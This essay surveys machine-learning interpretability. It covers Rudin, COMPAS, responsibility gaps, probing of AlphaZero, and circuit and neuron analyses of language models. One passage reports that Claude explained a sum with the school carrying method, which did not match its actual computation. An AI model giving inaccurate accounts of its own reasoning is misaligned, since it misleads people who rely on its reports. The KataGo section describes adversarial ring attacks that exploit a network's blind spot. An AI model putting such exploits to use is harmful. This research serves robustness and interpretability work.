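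Even then, the model could not supply the right answer, because the data did not show what happens to asthmatics who go home. The doctors had to delete the term or redraw it using their own judgement. Whether the original term was an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare with the care they actually get.

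### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for important decisions people should build models they can read, rather than use stand-in models to explain ones they can't. A stand-in that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other stand-in is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether a particular case belongs to the other 10%.

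An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. That might still be unfair, but a defendant challenging the score would need to know whether it depended on race itself or only on those other features.

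Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. A program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules, adding a rule only if it reduced errors enough to justify the extra length. Using data from Broward County, Florida, it produced rules predicting that three groups would be arrested within two years: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs over 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one mistake.

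The comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but a weaker one against neural networks. As Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. In Burrell's terms, it is opaque because it is secret. The pneumonia study is better evidence, since it compared readable models with networks that were opaque because of how they learned. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid is also better evidence. Different algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data.

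Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also proves less than it seems to. An explanation with some errors can't justify sending someone to prison, but it can still help people find a fault, as LIME did with the word "Posting". Rudin accepts something close to this when she writes that even an explanation method would have revealed a fault in a network for reading chest X-rays. The network had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from a certain type of machine.

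### Where readable models fall short

The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models cannot do every task. Computer scientists in Scientific American's article said that transparent methods may do well when a problem already comes as a set of facts, but are weaker at perception, or getting the facts out of raw data. Unlike a patient's age, the brightness of a single dot in a picture of a road means nothing by itself. A weighted sum of Pomerleau's 960 brightness values would be simple arithmetic, but nobody could learn from it what a road looks like.

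Rudin largely agrees about where interpretable models can match black boxes. She claims equal accuracy mainly for tables of meaningful features, and says only that "some forms of interpretability" are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. That position is hard to maintain if the decision depends on reading a scan or a long document, and nobody can write a chatbot as a short list of rules.

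Even a model made of tables can be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It scored 0.7833, almost the same as the best opaque method's 0.7835, but it had 4,456 terms, which would take 74 hours to read at one minute each. They instead showed the six most important terms for each of three patients, which makes the model readable for one decision at a time but not as a whole.

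Research from 2025 supports Rudin's view of data in tables, with a qualification. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models of the same general type as Caruana's with seven common alternatives on twenty data sets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that TabPFN, a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. That result is an average, so a readable model may still do as well on a particular table. Rudin has a proposal that would help to settle such cases, which is to require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

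### Matthias's responsibility gap

Suppose the hospitals had used the neural networks, and a patient with asthma had gone home and died. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it. Control requires foresight, because someone who can't tell what a machine will do can't choose between outcomes. A machine that learns acts on rules it acquired from experience, which neither its maker nor its operator wrote or can predict, so he concluded that neither of them is responsible. He thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

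The weak point in the argument is the step about foresight. Pomerleau did not foresee that his network would swerve at a bridge, but he knew it might do something dangerous, and there was a safety driver at the wheel. The pneumonia researchers refused to use their networks because they could not list what the networks had learned. In both cases people could not foresee the particular error but knew enough about the general risk to take precautions. They also had full control over whether to use the machine. Someone who puts an unpredictable machine in charge of patients can therefore be held responsible for that choice, even if they could not have predicted which patient it would harm.

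Developers can foresee the behaviour of some learning systems better than others. If they freeze a model before release, they can test the version that people will use. Matthias's argument applies better to a machine that keeps changing after release, because its makers may never have seen the version that does the harm.

Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology, and he thinks it can even extend to machines. The first claim is persuasive, since we can ask one person for reasons, blame another and demand repairs from a third. Extending the practice to machines is less helpful. Engineers can correct a network by retraining it, as Pomerleau did, but that gives an injured person nobody to hold to account.

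Peter Königs argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that the burden of proof is on those who believe in the gap, and that they have not made clear when it arises or why it would be so bad if it did. It probably does arise in some cases. A developer may test a system thoroughly, warn its users and monitor it, and the system may still do harm in a way no reasonable person would have expected. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a well-tested drug has an unknown side effect, and the manufacturer can still compensate the victims. Matthias could reply that such cases are rare with drugs and would become routine with learning machines. Philosophy alone can't settle whether they would, because that depends on how well people can test the machines.

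In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They describe three gaps besides the one in blame: people may be unable to explain their actions to those affected, officials may be unable to account for decisions to the public, and engineers may be unaware of their duty to prevent harm. They reject both the view that nothing can close these gaps and the view that there is no problem. They propose designing the machine and the organisation around it together, so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

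Holding people accountable for choosing to deploy a system does much to settle who is to blame for its results, but much less to explain them. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who relies on the score without knowing this is responsible for the sentence, but could not correctly tell the defendant what the score was based on. A hospital could accept the blame for using an opaque risk score and compensate the family, but its doctors might still be unable to say why the score was so low.

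## 2016 to 2026: what game-playing systems learned without human examples

Doctors could see that the asthma rule was dangerous because they knew more medicine than the model had learned. In board games, people no longer have that advantage. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Nine years later, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people still did not understand the general idea behind the move.

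AlphaGo started by learning from games between people. Two later DeepMind programs used no human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, a method called self-play, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

The two programs learn in much the same way. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a score for the expected result. The score ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network's weights start out random, so at first the probabilities and scores are useless.

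Before each move, the program searches by following a line of play from the current position. It favours moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches a new position, the network scores that position, and the program uses the score to update the average score of every move that led there. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that repeats this 800 times per move.

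Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search ends up trying them 200, 520 and 80 times. The search has spread its 800 tries 25%, 65% and 10%, and those shares become the network's new target. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ πᵢ log pᵢ

Here v is the network's score, z is the final result of the game, p is the network's probability for a move and π is that move's share of the search. If the network scored the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the score. The second part is 1.12 in this example and would fall to 0.86 if the probabilities matched the search shares. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets.

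Samuel's checkers program also learned by comparing its scores with the results of looking further ahead, but Samuel had chosen the features it could use. AlphaZero's engineers gave it only the rules and a plain description of the board. A network trained on labelled photographs may form something like our concept of a dog because people marked which photographs show dogs. But nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards human ideas about chess, so it could in principle win by using features of a position that no player has ever noticed. An explanation in the usual chess terms might then sound plausible but misdescribe how AlphaZero chose its moves.

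### Searching AlphaZero for human chess concepts

To test whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) wrote those concepts as formulas in the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Some formulas give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others give quantities, such as how freely a player's pieces can move. Many came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116.

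They then ran the network on positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 layers produced. For each concept and layer, they fitted a weighted sum of those numbers, called a probe, to predict the concept's value. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training, without changing the network itself.

A probe for a quantity scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Suppose the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average, 2, would give a total of 2, so the probe scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The researchers also tried probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. These probes did badly for many concepts, which shows that training had made the information easier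 to read.

Researchers found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with a score above 0.75. To see which concepts mattered at each stage, the researchers also fitted a stand-in model that used a few of them to predict AlphaZero's own scores for positions.

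| Training step | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space begin to help predict AlphaZero's scores |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help, and matter much more from 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts improve sharply |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settle close to those in chess books |

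Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps judged material crudely, while the version at 32,000 steps judged it mostly well. He found later versions better at protecting the king and at judging which attacks would work. His account supports the order in the table.

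However, the same training procedure did not always produce the same player. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. In two training runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in two other runs it gave the second reply a similar probability. Even someone who knew all the training code could not have predicted which reply would get the higher probability in a given run.

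The study also left a lot unexplained. Probes never worked well for some concepts, particularly those about pawns. Stockfish's formulas for threats and material became harder to find in the later layers as AlphaZero got stronger. Most other concepts stopped becoming clearer by about the tenth layer, so the remaining layers were either choosing moves or computing something not on the list of concepts. The researchers tried splitting the network's activity into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

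A successful probe shows only that information is present in the network. The network may not use it, or may use other information that usually occurs with it. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers could test this by altering the numbers inside the network and watching what changes, as people who study circuits do, but the alteration might push the network into a state that never occurs in play.

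### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Probes like these can find only concepts that somebody has already written down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ones. In positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected. They then looked for sets of weights, most of them zero, that made the weighted sum of the network's internal values higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one at every step, and treated each set as a candidate concept.

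To check that a candidate concept was useful, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether that version chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. The earlier version had to agree with the final version less than 20% of the time before this training, a requirement that ruled out 97.6% of candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates for not being new enough. A candidate counted as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games.

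The students in the final test were four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

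| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper's percentage for the fourth player fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15, which would make the second figure 46%.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

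In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and went from solving none of the four puzzles for that concept to solving two.

This is good evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero, but weak evidence about how much. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and that the first set may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group that worked on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, which would have helped to rule this out. The researchers had also kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so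 we can infer little from the results about the great majority that they discarded.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters could explain what they had learned. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. A player can learn from examples to find the right kind of move without being able to state a rule, as Samuel found when he consulted checkers experts.

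Go professionals may have learned from computers in a similar way. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This complexity peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory and has stayed high. But it began rising around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation.

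### The Go programs that amateurs could outthink

By 2022, the strongest Go program that anyone could download was KataGo, which also learned by self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program only to beat it. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see its weights.

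The researchers' program first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked mainly when KataGo played without searching, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule. They then trained their program again, and it found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the program's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

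The attack won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacking program was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the program's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. The trick also worked on several other leading Go programs.

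People had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Finding it did not require understanding the network. When the researchers compared ring-shaped groups with almost identical groups that did not close, they found a few parts of the network that responded very differently to the two, but this only began to explain the error.

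KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original attack soon stopped working. But after more training, the attacking program used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a repaired version from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly:

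- **More practice on ring positions.** A new attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** After each round, KataGo could usually beat the attacks it had trained against. A new attack still won 81% of games against the final version at a lower search setting, although training the attack took less than 5% as much computing as training that version.
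- **A different type of network.** The researchers trained a professional-level Go program with another internal design, and ring attacks beat it too.

The last result suggests that the original network design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. These tests cover networks up to May 2024, and later versions may be better defended.

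The blind spot also shows how probes could mislead researchers. A probe for whether a group of stones is safe might be very accurate on positions from ordinary games, where large rings are rare. Researchers could then conclude that the network had learned the human concept of safety, when it had learned one that usually matches the human concept but differs on rings.

### Do people need new words for machine concepts?

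Hewitt and colleagues think this kind of mistake is common. They argue that machines have concepts we lack, and that even concepts that look the same as ours usually differ on closer inspection. If researchers find a unit that responds to positive and negative film reviews and call it the "sentiment" unit, the name encourages them to assume the unit matches what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to check whether it does.

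They also think new words would make it easier to talk about machine concepts at a useful level of detail. A list of every calculation is too detailed to help, and a remark such as "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is too vague. As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers. Another stood for what the model treats as a good answer, so people could ask for one and see what it produced.

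One objection to coining new words is that we can always describe an unfamiliar concept in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house", which would also leave us without words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but they claim in their paper's title that we can't do without them, and the evidence from games doesn't support that. Go players explained the ring attack in ordinary language, and the grandmasters improved without a name for what they had learned. Having a word for something also doesn't mean we understand it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge.

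### Understanding a result without understanding its source

In science, it may not be enough to learn from examples. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks new tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. According to the same report, however, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

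Krenn's worry is about understanding results, which is different from understanding the systems that find them. For example, a neural network found the ring attack, and a Go expert then learned it from records of the network's games, well enough to use it without a computer's help. The expert did not need to know how the network's weights had produced its moves.

Outsiders can't inspect the model that found the proof, and even someone with its weights could not at present fully explain how it produced the proof. This doesn't matter for the theorem, because every step of the argument is written down, and mathematicians have never needed to know what happened in a colleague's brain to check a proof. Lean's verification alone would not have satisfied Krenn, since a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person can follow it.

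Many AI outputs come with no argument that people can check separately. A pneumonia risk score is just a number, and the only reason to believe it is trust in the model that produced it. Even when people can check each result, they learn little about how the system will behave on a different kind of problem. Before 2022, players had learned a great deal of Go by studying KataGo's moves in a huge number of games, but they had not learned from those games that it could lose to a ring of stones.

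## 2020 to 2026: attempts to take neural networks apart

A Go expert could learn the ring attack from game records without knowing why KataGo's network had failed to detect it. Researchers have to trace the computation inside a network to find out how it gets from its input to its answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this, much as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. It has succeeded most completely with networks small enough for one team to check nearly every part.

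### A network that adds by going round a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network was a transformer, the type used in chatbots, but with only one layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those within about 1,400 passes through the data but still failed on the rest. It started getting new sums right only after roughly 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

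Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5. Two rules from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

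sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These belong to an angle of 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is the correct time five hours after 9 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

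With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are 3.2° apart, and the right answer would outscore the next one by only 0.0015. The network got a clearer result by using five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round instead of one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour scores −1.97.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. The predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five circles, but slightly better when they removed everything except the five circles, which is strong evidence that the rest did not help the predictions. They also found that the circles had begun to form soon after the network memorised its examples, long before its answers to new sums improved.

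This account closely matched only about 85% of the 512 hidden units, and it did not fully explain how units that add numbers and replace negative results with zero can multiply a cosine by a sine. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained the multiplication for a similar network. Each unit in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which gives the product.

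### A second method for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that learned to do these sums differently, by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 60° again.

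The average lies inside the circle, and the further apart the two numbers are, the closer it is to the centre. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the average is at the centre and has no direction, so the network needs other circles to find the answer. The researchers could therefore tell the methods apart by checking the network's confidence, which varies between pairs of numbers if the network averages but stays about the same if it multiplies.

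Small changes in a network's design or training settings could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both. So a full explanation of one network could be wrong for another, even if both gave the right answers. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the two methods are versions of one more abstract procedure, in which each group of units narrows down the possible answers until only one fits every group. Even if they are right, predicting which sums will be hardest for a network still requires knowing which version it uses.

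### Why large models are harder

Nanda and colleagues had a great advantage because they already understood modular addition. Nobody has a comparable theory of everything a language model does. The parts of larger networks are also harder to label. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron (another name for a hidden unit) in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they appear to have several unrelated functions.

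The leading explanation has been superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. They proposed that a network can keep track of more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, and represents each feature by a pair of values:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
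|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read off a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by that feature's number for the neuron in the table and adds the results. If a text is French and nothing else, the neurons hold 1 and 0. The reading for French is 1, and the readings for the other two features are −0.5, which the network can turn into zero by ignoring negative numbers. If the text is both French and legal, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for French and legal are each 0.5 instead of 1.

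Superposition works well when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw it arise on its own in tiny networks. A network with two dimensions for storing five features arranged them as a regular pentagon when they were rare, but stored only the two most important when they were common.

If large models work this way, researchers will learn little by reading one neuron at a time. The first neuron in the table responds to all three features, and a different set of pairs would have worked just as well.

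### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. It takes the values of a group of neurons and tries to rebuild them by adding up a few entries from a long list of possible features. Training reduces

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total strength of the features used)

where λ sets how strongly the second part discourages using many features. If the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, an autoencoder that has learned the three features in the table can rebuild these values exactly from French at strength 1 and legal at strength 1. With λ at 0.1, this costs 0.2.

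But suppose the list has room for a fourth entry, with the values 0.5 and 0.87. The autoencoder can then use that entry alone, with a penalty of 0.1. So training favors adding a feature for French legal texts, even if the original network handles French and law separately. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on how long they make the list and how they set λ.

In 2024 Anthropic used the method to extract 34 million features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model started describing itself as the bridge. But the features were far from a complete list of what the model knew. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

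The rebuilt values also lack some of the information that the model uses to predict text. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers substitute them for the originals, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That loss comes from replacing the values at a single layer, and tracing a circuit means replacing them at several.

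An autoencoder can also produce readable features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Common automatic scores often don't distinguish these features from those of a trained network. A long list of readable features is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the parts the model uses. The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is stronger, because turning it up changed what Claude wrote. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests.

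### Tracing circuits in Claude

Knowing a model's features doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for studying this, called circuit tracing, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate what the neurons in each layer pass on to later layers. They then substituted it for the neurons, creating a "replacement model" whose parts people can try to label. For a given prompt, software draws a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced the next word.

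In one example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in Claude itself, and it answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is much better evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that Claude used the intermediate step.

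Another prompt asked for 36 + 59. One path through the graph estimated the rough size of the total, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, a plausible explanation that did not match the steps in the graph. The path for the last digit is addition modulo 10, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in the same year that three other language models use circles to add, similar to Nanda's small network.

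Anthropic's researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure relies on their own judgement and is a share of prompts, not of the model they understood. Even a successful graph showed only part of the computation behind one answer, and the researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

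The replacement model also leaves some of Claude's computation unexplained. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier words the model draws on. The replacement model copied Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, though Anthropic later extended the method to some of them. Where the features failed to reproduce what Claude's neurons did, the researchers added the difference back as an unexplained correction. The graph therefore ends in Claude's answer even if much of that answer comes from the corrections. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement without corrections predicted the same next word as the original only half the time.

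### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Even if researchers find a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network, a different circuit might give them too. For example, a network might need to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check whether only the first is on, check whether only the second is on, and answer yes if either is true. The two methods agree on all four possible inputs.

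In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough to examine every possible circuit. They found many circuits within a single network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations that fitted equally well. The usual tests could not identify one as the true explanation. The researchers suggest that this may not matter if people only need to predict and change what the network does. It matters more if they need to know the real reason for a decision, as a rejected loan applicant might.

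Large models also have too many candidates for anyone to check, and some versions of the search are provably hard. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a circuit of 26 components that helped it choose "Mary". When they switched off the components that normally supplied the name, others made up for much of the loss. Measuring only the effect of removal would therefore have underestimated what the original components did. Joseph Miller and colleagues later showed that a circuit's score can also depend heavily on how researchers switch parts off, for instance by setting them to zero or to their average value.

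*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the trouble starts earlier, because researchers have no clear account of what counts as a circuit. This seems right for large models. In the adding network, researchers could use the mathematics to tell where one part ended and the next began, but they have no similar guide to where the circuit for choosing "Mary" ends.

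### Do circuits survive further training?

An explanation of a self-learning system is less useful if further training makes it out of date. In 2024, Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues tracked the circuits, or groups of connected components, that carried out simple tasks in a family of language models with up to 2.8 billion weights as the models were trained on 300 billion tokens. The components in a circuit sometimes changed, but the overall method usually stayed the same, so a description of the method could remain accurate through further training.

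Fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose, seems to reuse much of what the network has already learned. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied a circuit that a language model used to track which object was in which box. Fine-tuned versions of the model used the same circuit and differed mainly in using it more effectively. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

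However, Xu Wang, Yan Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that earlier studies had used tasks the models could already do well. They chose mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improved the models' performance. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed considerably. It makes sense that a circuit changes more when the model has more to learn. None of these studies followed a model that developers update every few hours using people's reactions, as Cursor does with Composer.

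### Cammarata's case that neurons are readable

In October 2026, a dispute began over whether researchers had been wrong to give up on reading neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, and he helped describe the neuron for cats and cars in 2020. He now thinks it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

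Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that later networks use. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they combine unrelated things.

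He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions started with one function and spread to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata's best-known figure, 90%, comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate directions. He estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% is the share of neuron directions that people can label, and it does not measure how much of the model's behaviour those labels explain.

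As Cammarata says, the 90% figure also depends on how we define one job and whether we include weak responses. One neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including the weak responses arguably gives it several jobs instead of one. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and standards, so the jump to 90% does not show how much more readable the models themselves have become.

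### Testing the claim

A label is more convincing if someone can use it to predict what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested labels this way on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the task was to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text.

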